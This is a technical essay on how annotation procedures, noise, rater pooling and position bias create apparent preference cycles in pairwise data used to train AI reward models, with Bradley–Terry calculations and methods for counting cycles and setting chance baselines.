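# How annotation procedures create apparent cycles in preference data

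## What a preference cycle is and when it counts as an artifact

A preference cycle, or circular triad, is a set of three choices in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Preferences without cycles are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Psychologists and economists have looked for cycles in people's choices, often between gambles, since the 1950s. Cycles now also matter in practice to developers of AI systems, who train their models on choices between two responses and find that some of those choices form cycles.

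In pairwise labeling, a rater, who may be a person or another AI model, sees one prompt with two responses and says which is better. Developers like this method because, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. The developers use the labels to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score, and then train the chat model to produce responses that score well. That single score reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, but also, on Lambert's list, the rater's culture and the interface the rater used.

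### Why a score cannot hold a cycle

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace back to a paper of 1929. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

The score difference a − b equals the log-odds of choosing response A over response B. Suppose three packing lists for a camping trip, A, B and C, score 2, 1 and 0. The model then predicts that raters choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time.

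Suppose instead that raters choose A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. To match these majorities, a would have to be greater than b, b greater than c, and c greater than a, which is impossible. With equally many labels on each pair, the best fit gives all three lists the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, so it misses all three majorities.

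Cycles also rule out a looser formula, which requires only that the response the majority prefers get the higher score. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, ties aside, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

The Bradley–Terry model is stricter than that, because the score gaps around a loop must cancel: (a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that scores can reproduce a set of log-odds if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop. In the cyclic example, each log-odds is 0.69, so the sum is about 2.1. The cyclic component is the part of the results that no assignment of scores can reproduce.

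Preference data can have a cyclic component without containing a preference cycle. In one of Xing's examples, A is truly the best response, B is second and C is worst, and most raters choose the better response in every pair. But they see some differences more easily than others. 60% choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 88% choose B over C. The fitted scores rank B first because, with equal numbers of labels per pair, the fit in effect ranks responses by their total wins, and B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

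A reward model discards the cyclic component of preference data, and whether that is a problem depends on what caused the cycle. If raters really hold cyclic preferences, a single score can't represent them, and developers could use models that can, such as those that *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) discusses. If the labeling procedure created the cycle, a more flexible model would only learn the procedure's quirks more faithfully, so the money would be better spent on improving the procedure.

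### Where cycles come from

The most ordinary source of apparent cycles is random error. A rater with a firm order A, B, C can misread a response, click the wrong button or waver over a close pair. If a rater chooses among the three packing lists at exactly the Bradley–Terry odds above, the three answers will form a cycle about one time in eight, even though the rater has no cyclic preference. Error is a limited explanation, though. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, cite a study in which attributing all the cycles to error required assuming error rates above 25%.

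A procedure can also bias choices systematically. Xing writes the log-odds of a choice as the true gap between the responses, multiplied by how much attention the comparison gets, plus a default term that covers order, format and eye-catching features. If raters simply like short answers, the bias attaches to the response. It shifts every comparison with that response by the same amount, so the log-odds around a loop still sum to zero, and the bias becomes part of that response's score without creating a cycle. If the bias attaches to the pair, because of how or when the rater saw those two responses together, the shifts need not cancel, and a cycle can appear among responses that every rater would put in the same order. Counting cycles therefore detects at most some of the bias, and a dataset with few cycles may still come from a badly biased procedure.

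Annotation procedures can change people's choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short stretches of driving in a simple game with set points: minus one for each move, plus one for a coin, and plus fifty for the goal. The researchers kept the points the same and changed the training, the information displayed, or only the wording of the question. Each kind of change shifted the stated preferences in at least some settings, although rewording the question worked less dependably than the other two. The experiments concerned driving rather than chat responses and did not count cycles, so they show only that the same underlying values can produce different labels.

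The procedural features to examine are which response comes first or on the left, whether raters may call a tie, how tired or practiced they are, whether guidelines or raters change between batches of labels, and whether raters see pairs, lists or single responses.

Pooling raters' preferences can also produce a cycle, even when no rater makes an error and the procedure is sound. Suppose three raters rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Social choice theorists call this the Condorcet paradox. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) works through the same case with tables of wins and losses. Averaging the three transitive tables puts each response a third of a point ahead of one rival and a third of a point behind the other.

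Liu and colleagues drew random mixtures of the six possible orders of three responses and found that about 6% of the mixtures gave a majority cycle. If raters draw their rankings independently from a distribution in which no response is overwhelmingly favored, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Raters who mostly agree would produce far fewer cycles, so 6% is a poor estimate of the rate in a real labeling project.

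Even one person's choices can form a cycle when they are pooled. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. She picks the alumni center over the library 20 times out of 30, the library over the coffee shop 20 times out of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times out of 30. She always picks the place nearest her classroom, and she teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays. Her preferences are transitive on any given day, but her combined choices form a cycle. A rater who cares most about accuracy in one session and about tone in the next could produce the same pattern. An inequality in the same paper limits what mixing can produce. If the same mixture of transitive orders underlies all three pairs, the three percentages around the cycle cannot add up to more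 than 200. Mixing alone therefore cannot explain a cycle in which every majority is well above two thirds.

Pooling also makes it hard to interpret the cycles Xing found in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of two language models. Among 32 models and 15,001 decisive votes, the cyclic component made up 4.2% of the squared size of the log-odds, against an average of 2.5% in simulations with sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). Counting ties as half a win weakens the result to p = 0.06. The excess is small and probably real. But the items are whole models rather than single responses, and the votes come from many people using many prompts, so Xing accepts that aggregation could have produced the excess.

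The remaining case is a stable cyclic preference in one person. An ordinary habit leads to it, which is choosing whichever option wins on more qualities. Say that A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. A rater who counts wins will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A every time. This is the Condorcet paradox again, with qualities in place of voters. *Transitivity in health utility measurement* describes an experiment built on this rule, with treatments that differed in the risk of immediate death, the years of life gained and the days of migraine per week.

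Birnbaum (2020), *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, has perhaps the clearest evidence that some people really do have cyclic preferences. A hundred people made every choice within 11 triples of gambles, and later made them all again. One triple offered equal chances of £15, £15 or £3; a sure £10; and equal chances of £27, £5 or £5. For that triple, 26 people gave the same cycle both times and nobody gave the opposite cycle both times, a pattern that random errors would be unlikely to produce. Under Birnbaum's model, which separates true preferences from errors, an estimated 18% of people had that cycle on average over the 11 triples, though only three triples gave convincing evidence of it. The cycle ran in the opposite direction from the one the gambles' designers had predicted.

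Regenwetter and colleagues, by contrast, reanalyzed Tversky's 1969 gambling experiment and more than 20 other studies, and concluded that transitive preferences that vary from moment to moment could account for most of the data. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* likewise calls violations of transitivity relatively scarce. Birnbaum objects that the inequality tested in the reanalysis can hold even when most participants have cyclic preferences, so passing the test is weaker evidence of transitivity than it seems. The dispute is not settled, but even the evidence for cycles comes from gambles that researchers constructed to provoke them, and nobody constructs chat responses that way. A stable cyclic preference should therefore be the last explanation to consider for a cycle in AI preference data.

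### The test for an artifact

A procedural artifact is a pattern in the labels that would vanish if someone collected the same preferences from the same raters in another reasonable way. This test relies on what Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, calls procedure invariance, the principle that the method of asking should not change how the options are ranked. Similarly, if you weigh two stones on a pan balance and then on a sliding scale, the same stone will come out heavier.

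Slovic reports an apparent cycle that was mostly an artifact. On the floor of a Las Vegas casino, researchers offered gamblers a safe bet (11 chances in 12 to win 12 chips) and a long shot (2 chances in 12 to win 79), each with some chance of a loss. Of those who chose the safe bet, 87% then set a higher selling price on the long shot. If prices accurately measure worth, these preferences form a cycle, because the gamblers preferred the safe bet to the long shot, preferred the long shot to the safe bet's price, and valued that price the same as the safe bet. In a later study, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman asked people who showed this pattern to choose among the two bets and a sum of cash between their two prices. Only 10% of the patterns were cyclic. The other 90% came from combining choices with prices that didn't match them, most often because people overpriced the long shot.

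Random error needs a separate check, because a cycle that disappears when the rater answers the same questions again under the same procedure is noise. A cycle that comes from pooling raters may or may not be an artifact. With the three raters who rank A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, the majorities would cycle even if every rater labeled every pair, because the disagreement is real. Suppose instead that most raters rank A, B, C and a few rank C, B, A. If a rater from the majority labels A against B and B against C, and a dissenter labels A against C, the data contain a cycle that is in neither rater's preferences nor the majority's. The cycle would not appear if one rater labeled all three pairs.

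The test is hard to apply when the rater had no preference before the question. Slovic argues more broadly that people often construct a preference while answering, out of whatever the question brings to mind. "The same preferences, collected in another way" then doesn't refer to anything fixed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found signs of this in two collections of ratings of AI prompts and responses, PRISM and PluriHarms, where dropping inconsistent raters could flip the majority view of whether a prompt was harmful. One rater scored the same neutral reply to a question about Kanye West as a role model at 87 and later at 54. The reply could fairly be read as balanced or as evasive. Another rater gave a two-line exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which looks more like having no view at all. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the first case as a constructed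 preference, which carries a weak signal about what the rater cares about, and the second as a non-attitude, which carries none. Asking in several equivalent ways helps to find both, though it will miss raters who consistently take "helpful" to mean something other than what the guidelines mean by it.

Between two rounds of choices, Birnbaum's participants had to rank the three gambles in each triple, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle. On the triple described above, 59 people gave the common cycle before the ranking and 39 gave it afterwards. The ranking may have helped some of them notice an order they already held, or it may have created that order, and the labels would look the same either way. Both procedures are reasonable. A team with such a cycle can report that its raters cycle when they choose in pairs and do so less after ranking. The team then has to decide which version of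 the preferences the reward model should learn and defend that decision on other grounds, such as which procedure comes closer to how people will actually use the responses.

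## Counting cycles and setting the chance baseline

A team that suspects its annotation procedure is producing cycles needs to know how many cycles its labels contain and how many ordinary noise would produce. Counting the cycles is simple arithmetic, but estimating the baseline takes more care because it depends on how far apart the responses are in quality.

### Counting cycles from wins

Kendall and Babington Smith published the method in 1940. One rater compares every pair among n responses once, with no option to call a tie. If s is the number of wins for each response, then

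number of cycles = C(n, 3) − sum of C(s, 2).

Here C(n, 3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 is the number of triples, and C(s, 2) = s(s − 1)/2 is the number of pairs among the s responses that a given response beat.

The three pairwise choices among three responses can come out in eight ways. Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995) point out in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices* that in six of these, one item wins twice, another wins once and the third never wins. In the other two, each item wins once, which makes a cycle. Every transitive triple therefore has exactly one response that beats both of the others, and a response with s wins does so in C(s, 2) triples. Adding up C(s, 2) over all the responses gives the number of transitive triples, and the remaining triples are cyclic.

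Suppose a rater ranks four packing lists A, B, C and D from best to worst and chooses accordingly in all six pairs. The lists have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, so they beat both other lists in 3, 1, 0 and 0 triples. The sum is 4, which is the total number of triples, so there are no cycles. Now suppose the rater makes the same choices except that D beats A. The wins become 2, 2, 1 and 1, the sum falls to 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2, and the other two triples are cycles. In one, A beats B, B beats D and D beats A. In the other, A beats C, C beats D and D beats A.

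Two is also the maximum number of cycles possible among four responses. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (Kułakowski, 2017) restates the maximum for n responses as (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence is 1 minus the number of cycles divided by this maximum. A single changed label has therefore lowered the coefficient from 1 (perfect consistency) to 0.

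That seems harsh for one slip, and it follows from counting in triples. If a rater with a transitive order reverses two responses that are k places apart, the result is k − 1 cycles, one for each response in between. Swapping neighbors produces none, so the count misses the mistake a careful rater is most likely to make, which is to confuse two close responses. A slip between the best and the worst produces the most cycles. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, remarks that Kendall and Babington Smith gave only simplicity and convenience as reasons for using triples. Slater instead counts the fewest choices one would have to reverse to get a transitive order, which is one for the four packing lists. This is a fairer measure of error, but it becomes hard to compute as the number of responses grows.

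One example in the 1940 paper is a dog's choices between six foods, offered in pairs. The documentation for a cycle-counting function from the University of Tübingen lists five cycles among these choices, out of a possible eight. The dog chose meat over each of the other four foods, and each of those over apple, so its choice of apple over meat created four of the five cycles. Reversing that choice would leave only one. A team with a high count should check whether a few labels account for most of it before looking for a cause that affects the whole dataset.

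### The chance baseline

A rater who flips a coin for every pair makes all eight outcomes for a triple equally likely. Two of the eight are cycles, so on average 25% of triples will be cyclic. For six foods that means 5 triples out of 20, which matches the dog's count. The dog's coefficient of consistence is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375, which is the average for coin flips, though it could be mistaken for modest consistency. That average changes with the number of responses. It is 0.75 for three, 0.5 for four and close to 0 for a large set, so coefficients from sets of different sizes are not comparable. The share of cyclic triples is a better number to report, because its coin-flip average is always 25%.

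With only a few responses, even perfectly transitive choices from one rater can't rule out coin flips, which produce a transitive set 38% of the time with four responses and 12% of the time with five. Iida's *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix* lists the maximum number of cycles at which one can still reject random choice at roughly the 5% level. The limit is one cycle for six items, three for seven, seven for eight and thirteen for nine. With five or fewer items, no result can reject random choice. Since most prompts have only a handful of responses, the evidence has to come from pooling triples across many prompts.

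Coin flips are a low bar anyway. Hardly anyone doubts that raters do better than that. The more useful chance baseline is the share of triples that would be cyclic if the rater's preferences were transitive and the choices merely noisy. If the choices are independent, the probability of a cycle is

P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) + P(B over A) × P(C over B) × P(A over C).

The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of each choice. For the three packing lists that scored 2, 1 and 0, the chance of a cycle in one direction is 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119 = 0.064, and the chance of a cycle in the other direction is 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.881 = 0.064, for a total of about 12.7%. Other gaps between the scores give very different baselines.

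| Gap between neighbors | Better response wins, neighbors | Better response wins, best against worst | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25.0% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 20.8% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 12.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% | 0.4% |

A cycle rate of 10% is unremarkable when the responses are nearly equal in quality, but alarming when they are far apart. A team can therefore lower its cycle rate without improving anything, by comparing strong responses with weak ones. Cycle rates from two datasets are comparable only after each has been measured against its own baseline.

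To compute that baseline, a team fits Bradley–Terry scores to the labels, uses the gaps between the fitted scores to calculate each triple's probability of a cycle, and averages over the triples. With one label per pair, these gaps come out too large. A response that won every comparison has no finite best score, because a higher score always fits a little better. The overestimated gaps make the baseline too low, so ordinary noise looks like an excess of cycles. Collecting several labels per pair reduces the problem. Simulation also helps. The team generates artificial labels from the fitted scores, analyzes them in the same way as the real ones, and compares the two results. Xing's comparison of Chatbot Arena votes with simulated votes was a test of this general kind.

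Triples that share a pair also share any mistake in how that pair was labeled, so treating them as independent observations makes the result look more certain than it is. Estimating the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts instead of individual triples avoids most of this problem.

### The direction of a cycle

In the calculation for the packing lists the two products came out equal. Under the Bradley–Terry model they always do. Dividing the first by the second gives

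P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) / [P(B over A) × P(C over B) × P(A over C)] = e^(loop sum),

where the loop sum is the log-odds of A over B, plus those of B over C, plus those of C over A. Scores make the loop sum zero, so the ratio is 1, and noise produces the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" exactly as often as its mirror image. (This is also why the table stops at 25%. When the two products are equal, neither can exceed one eighth.)

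A surplus of one direction is therefore a sign of something beyond Bradley–Terry noise. To test for this, the team has to name the responses by a property chosen before labeling, such as length or the model that wrote them. If A is always the shortest response and C the longest, a tendency among raters to cycle in a way that depends on length will make one direction more common. If the names were arbitrary, those cycles would be split evenly between the two directions, and the comparison would not detect the tendency.

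Careless clicks can make one direction of a cycle more common than the other, even when the rater has no cyclic preference and no bias. Suppose a rater with the firm order A, B, C picks the wrong response 10% of the time on every pair, however large the gap. The cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" takes one mistake and has a probability of 8.1%. Its mirror image takes two mistakes and has a probability of 0.9%, so the first is nine times as common. The Bradley–Terry model predicts no such surplus because it assumes mistakes are rare when the gap is large, which is reasonable for misjudgments but not for careless clicks. A surplus of the direction that takes only one mistake is therefore weaker evidence of cyclic preference or bias than a surplus of the other.

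The shape of the noise also matters a little. If a normal curve replaces the Bradley–Terry curve and the better of two neighboring items still wins 73% of the time, the split is about 47 to 53, with the two-mistake direction slightly ahead. A tilt that small means little. Larger tilts are worth following up with repeated choices, since Maas and colleagues argue that cycles are more likely to be genuine when the rater makes each choice the same way every time.

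### Separating scores from the cyclic component

Counting cycles uses only the winner of each pair. When there are enough labels to estimate how often each response wins, the log-odds contain more information. Suppose they are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.5 for A over C. The majorities are then 73%, 73% and 62%, and they are transitive. But if the log-odds were differences between the responses' scores, the third would have to be 2. The sum around the loop is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 instead of 0, and with equal numbers of labels on the three pairs, the closest set of scores misses each log-odds by a third of that sum, or 0.5.

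| Pair | Measured log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B over C | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C over A | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The score part corresponds to scores of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The last column is the cyclic component, which makes up a third of the total squared size of the log-odds (0.75 out of 2.25). On the same measure, Xing found 4.2% for Chatbot Arena.

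A cyclic component has to be fairly large before the majorities form a cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) works through triples in which the two neighboring score gaps are equal. In its example, the majorities form a cycle only when the cyclic part of each pair is more than twice that gap. For the responses in the table, the cyclic part would have to exceed 1.0, double its actual size. The same procedural bias can therefore produce majority cycles among responses with nearly equal scores and none among responses whose scores are far apart.

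A cyclic component can be detected with far fewer labels from the direction of the cycles than from their number. Suppose raters independently label this triple 200 times. The score part alone would produce about 42 cycles, 21 in each direction. Adding the cyclic component raises the expected total to only 49, well within the range of chance, but it changes the expected split to about 40 to 9, which chance would almost never produce.

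*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) gives the general method for any number of items and any pattern of missing pairs. The method uses least squares to find the scores whose differences best fit the measured values, with each pair weighted by its number of labels. The cyclic component is the part of the measured values that the scores don't fit. If every pair has the same number of labels, a response's score is the sum of its log-odds against all the others, divided by n.

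Jiang and colleagues then divide the cyclic component into a local part that shows up around triples and a part that shows up only around longer loops. If the cyclic component is nearly all local, the fine order may be unreliable while the coarse order is sound. They imagine a crowd of gourmets who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all put the second group above the first. Similarly, raters might cycle among several good answers but still reliably reject the bad ones, and a reward model could learn a good deal from their labels.

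The method accepts other measures of preference besides log-odds, including the difference between two win rates, but win-rate differences can produce a small cyclic component in perfectly transitive data. With neighboring gaps of 1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts win-rate differences of 0.46, 0.46 and 0.76, and the sum around the loop is 0.46 + 0.46 − 0.76 = 0.16 instead of zero. Log-odds would sum to zero here, but they are infinite for any pair on which every label agrees. The usual remedy is to add half a label to each side.

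Sampling error also produces a cyclic component. With 50 labels on each pair, the loop sum of 1.5 has a standard error of about 0.54, which puts it nearly three standard errors from zero. With 10 labels per pair the standard error is 1.2, and noise could easily produce a loop sum of 1.5. For larger sets, Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, test whether the least-squares remainder is larger than noise alone would produce. In their simulations the test detected cyclic structure considerably more often than one based on Kendall and Babington Smith's count. They developed it mainly for comparisons that record a margin, such as basketball scores, and treat the extension to plain choices more briefly.

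### Cycle rates in practice

*Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008) describes some of the most consistent raters on record. Six Microsoft employees experienced in judging search results decided which of two web pages was more relevant to a query. They had no option to call two pages equal. When a rater preferred one page to a second and the second to a third, the rater also preferred the first to the third more than 99% of the time, and the least consistent rater did so 98% of the time.

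These percentages refer to chains of two preferences. A transitive triple contains one such chain, and a cyclic triple contains three, all of them broken. If 1% of chains are broken, only about 0.3% of triples are cyclic. If coin flips decided every preference, 50% of chains would be broken and 25% of triples would be cyclic. It's therefore worth checking whether a published rate counts chains or triples before comparing it with another rate or with chance.

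The setup probably helped raters avoid cycles. The winning page from each comparison stayed for the next one, so raters could remember what they had just decided about it, and pages that a rater marked as bad dropped out of later comparisons. Judging relevance to a query is also a narrower task than judging which of two chat responses is better.

The same six people agreed with one another much less than with themselves. Two raters who saw the same pair gave the same preference only about three times in four. Each rater had a fairly stable order, but the orders differed. Gaps fitted to pooled labels are small when raters disagree, and small gaps imply many chance cycles. A baseline from pooled labels can therefore be far too high for triples that a single rater labeled, which would hide an excess of cycles within individual raters. Triples from one rater need gaps estimated from that rater's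 own labels, or at least from raters with similar preferences.

*Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research* (Tyumeneva and Vergeles, 2021) cites a study by Morris in which people ordered others by height and weight, and about 4% of the results violated transitivity. For items from a neuroticism questionnaire, the figure was between 12% and 25%. Height and weight certainly have an order, so the 4% gives some idea of how many violations misperception and carelessness can produce by themselves.

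Morris's figures cannot be compared directly with a rate of cycles under forced choice, because participants could also answer "equally". With three possible answers to each pair, a triple has 27 possible patterns, and 14 of them violate transitivity. Only two of the 14 are strict cycles, and the other 12 involve ties, as when someone rates A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. A rater who chose among the three answers at random with equal probability would violate transitivity in 52% of triples but produce a strict cycle in only 7%. There is no obvious reason why a random rater should choose "equal" a third of the time. Iida notes that a ninth or a seventeenth would be just as defensible, depending on the rating scale.

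Kendall and Babington Smith's formulas fail when ties are allowed. Kułakowski shows that allowing ties raises the maximum number of inconsistent triples among four items from two to four. If raters can choose a tie, the team should check each triple and report strict cycles separately from violations that involve a tie.

### When most pairs have no label

All of this assumes that raters labeled all three pairs in a triple. In many datasets they rarely do, and a dataset with two responses per prompt has no triples. Suppose a prompt has ten responses and raters label 9 of the 45 pairs, chosen at random. On average, fewer than one of the 120 triples will have all three labels. A report of "no cycles" from such data is true, but it is very weak evidence that the raters' preferences contain none. Reports should therefore always give the number of complete triples next to the number of cycles.

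On incomplete data, the formula based on wins errs in the opposite direction and can count cycles that don't exist. If a rater has labeled only A over B among three responses, the wins are 1, 0 and 0, and the formula returns 1 − 0 = 1 cycle, although there is none. The team therefore has to find the triples in which all three pairs are labeled and check each one for a cycle.

Missing pairs can also hide longer cycles. When every pair has a label, any longer cycle implies a cycle of three, so counting triples is enough to establish whether any cycles exist. This is no longer true when pairs are missing. Jiang and colleagues show a case with six items in which every complete triple is consistent, but a loop through all six is not. If the labeled pairs form a tree, they contain no loops. Scores then fit the log-odds perfectly whatever the raters prefer, and Singh and Davidov's test statistic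 is exactly zero. Connecting ten responses takes at least nine pairs, and a design that uses only nine to connect them cannot reveal any cycle.

How the pairs were chosen matters as much as how many there are. Carterette and colleagues suggest that, since their raters were so consistent, a sorting algorithm could replace the full set of comparisons and might even improve consistency. Sorting needs fewer labels because it skips pairs whose outcome follows from earlier choices, but those are the pairs that could have closed a cycle, so the labels would look more consistent even if the raters were not. If a team instead concentrates its labels on close pairs because they are the most informative, its complete triples will consist mostly of near-equal responses, and its raw cycle rate will be higher than for the dataset as a whole.

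Pooling raters can fill in missing pairs when many people judge the same items. In the Netflix ratings that Jiang and colleagues discuss, more than 99% of possible ratings were missing, but at least one person had rated both films in all but 0.22% of pairs. Models on a public leaderboard can reach similar coverage. But a response to a single prompt usually gets only a few labels, and if three people each judge a different pair in a triple, their combined judgments may form a cycle even if none of them has cyclic preferences.

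Planning for complete triples is safer. The team sets aside some prompts, picks three responses to each, and has one rater label all three pairs, spaced out among other work so that the rater is less likely to remember earlier choices. Collecting 1,000 such triples takes 3,000 labels. With a baseline of 12.7%, the standard error of the cycle rate is then about one percentage point, before allowing for uncertainty in the baseline, so an excess of three points would be hard to attribute to chance.

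## Which response is shown first or on the left

When a rater compares two responses, one must appear on the left of the screen, or first in the prompt if the rater is a language model. Position bias is a tendency to choose a response because of its position. Depending on the layout, meaning which response is put in which position, the same bias can produce extra cycles or hide cycles that ordinary noise would have produced.

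### How a layout creates or hides cycles

A simple model gives the response in the favored position a constant log-odds bonus h, the same way statisticians model home advantage in sports. For a rater who favors the left, the log-odds of choosing A over B are a − b + h when A is on the left and a − b − h when A is on the right.

Suppose h is 1 and the three packing lists again score 2, 1 and 0. The rater chooses A over B 88% of the time when A is on the left, but only 50% of the time when A is on the right. This bias is strong enough that if the software placed the lists at random, the rater would choose the left one in about 66% of comparisons. How often the rater's choices form a cycle depends heavily on the layout.

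| Layout | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|
| Any layout, rater without position bias | 12.7% |
| Sides chosen at random for each pair | 15.6% |
| Better response always on the left | 5.0% |
| Better response always on the right | 25.0% |
| Circular: A left of B, B left of C, C left of A | 21.9% |
| Circular, reversed: B left of A, C left of B, A left of C | 25.0% |

If A is shown left of B, B left of C and C left of A, the bonus favors A over B, B over C and C over A. This adds 3h to the loop sum, which would be zero if only the scores mattered. When h is 1, this cycle becomes e³, or about 20, times as common as the reverse cycle. In a layout that isn't circular, two of the bonuses favor one direction around the loop and one favors the other, so the loop sum is h or −h. Three bonuses of equal size cannot cancel, so no single layout of a triple is neutral.

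When the better response is always on the left, a bias toward the left adds to the rater's preference for the better response, so the rater looks more reliable than an unbiased one. A team could cause this by accident if it always put the stronger model's response on the left. In the extreme case, a rater clicks left every time without reading. If the software takes pairs from a list and always puts the earlier response on the left, this rater will produce a ranking with no cycles and look like the best rater on the project in a consistency check. If each triple were instead laid out in a circle (A left of B, B left of C, C left of A), all of this rater's triples would be cycles, and with random sides, a quarter would be.

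Adding raters doesn't help if they all share the bias and see the same circular layout. Suppose the lists score 0.6, 0.3 and 0, with h still at 1. With A left of B, B left of C and C left of A, raters choose A over B 79% of the time, B over C 79% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. The probability that the majorities form a cycle is 39% with one rater, 73% with eleven and 98% with 101. With enough raters, the majorities under this layout will cycle whenever h is larger than the gap between A and C. Under the reversed layout, h only has to be larger than both the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C.

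The three percentages in this example add up to more than 200, the maximum for any mixture of transitive orders. A team that used that limit to rule out mixing could easily conclude that its raters really had cyclic preferences.

### Randomizing, counterbalancing and showing both orders

The software can randomize the positions of the responses each time a rater sees a pair. Position bias then favors no particular response, and with enough labels the majority preferences give the right order. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2006) applies the same idea to search engines, whose users tend to click on higher results regardless of relevance.

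But randomizing turns the bias into noise without removing it. As Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) put it in *Fragile Preferences*, it only randomizes which option benefits. With h at 1, the rater chooses the first packing list over the second 69% of the time instead of 73%, as a slightly less careful rater without bias might. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these labels gives an estimated gap between neighbors of about 0.8 instead of 1. The chance baseline computed from those smaller gaps is 15.6%, the same as the actual cycle rate. A team that randomizes and then compares its cycles with the baseline will therefore find no excess, even though position bias produced about a fifth of the cycles.

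Counterbalancing means giving each pair the same number of labels in each layout. If ten raters label a pair and the layout is chosen at random for each rater, the split will be 7–3 or more uneven about a third of the time. Counterbalancing makes the split 5–5, but each label is still as biased as before.

Teams that collect one label per pair can create extra cycles by balancing the layout so that each response in a triple appears once on the left and once on the right. Only the two circular layouts do this. In the example, a team that used them equally often would get cycles in 23% of triples, against 16% with random sides. The problem shrinks with more responses but doesn't disappear. When five responses each appear twice on each side, half of the triples have a circular layout, compared with a quarter under random placement. It is safer to balance across raters by showing half of them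 the mirror image of the layout that the other half sees.

The most expensive option is to show each rater every pair in both orders and keep only the pairs on which the two answers agree. If the two answers are independent, the bias cancels exactly among the pairs that remain, because the log-odds of choosing A both times rather than B both times are

(a − b + h) + (a − b − h) = 2(a − b).

In the example, the rater's two answers agree on half of the neighboring pairs and on 71% of comparisons between the best and worst lists. Only 18% of triples keep all three pairs, and 2.8% of those are cycles. The 2.8% isn't comparable to the original 12.7%, because an unbiased rater who answered every question twice would also get 2.8%.

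If the team records the disagreements as ties, about 43% of all triples in the example violate transitivity in some way, although only 0.5% are strict cycles. A very strong bias makes nearly every pair a tie. Yin and colleagues found this when they asked three small language models which of two colors was better for a child's room. At temperature zero, the setting at which a model almost always gives its most likely answer, the models chose the same position at least 98% of the time in all twelve combinations of model and color quality. Averaging the two orders would have suggested that the models had no preferences. But when the researchers raised the temperature and repeated the questions many times, they found a significant preference in eight of the twelve combinations.

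### Estimating the bias with an order term

If the software records the layout with every label, the team can estimate the bias and separate it from the scores. Davidson and Beaver proposed the standard model in 1977. It gives each response a strength, which is e raised to the power of its score, and multiplies the strength of the response in the favored place by a constant g:

P(A over B, with A in the favored place) = g × (strength of A) / [g × (strength of A) + strength of B].

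This is the bonus model with g written for e^h. In the packing list example, g is 2.72, the strengths of A and B are 7.39 and 2.72, and the formula gives 88% as before. Fitting the model requires one extra column in an ordinary logistic regression, set to 1 when the response is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. Fitting sets h so that the expected number of left wins equals the actual number. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) documents a free package that includes this order effect.

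The order term also allows a better chance baseline, because the team can calculate it for the layouts that the rater actually saw.

The model can't separate position bias from preference if the layout never varies. Suppose a team shows three responses only in the circular layout and measures log-odds of 1.3 for A over B, 1.3 for B over C and 0.4 for C over A. A gap of 0.3 between neighbors fits these numbers exactly, either with a position bias h of 1 or with no position bias and a cyclic component of 1 on every pair. More labels from the same layout can't distinguish these explanations. The team has to reverse the order of some pairs or estimate the raters' bias from other prompts.

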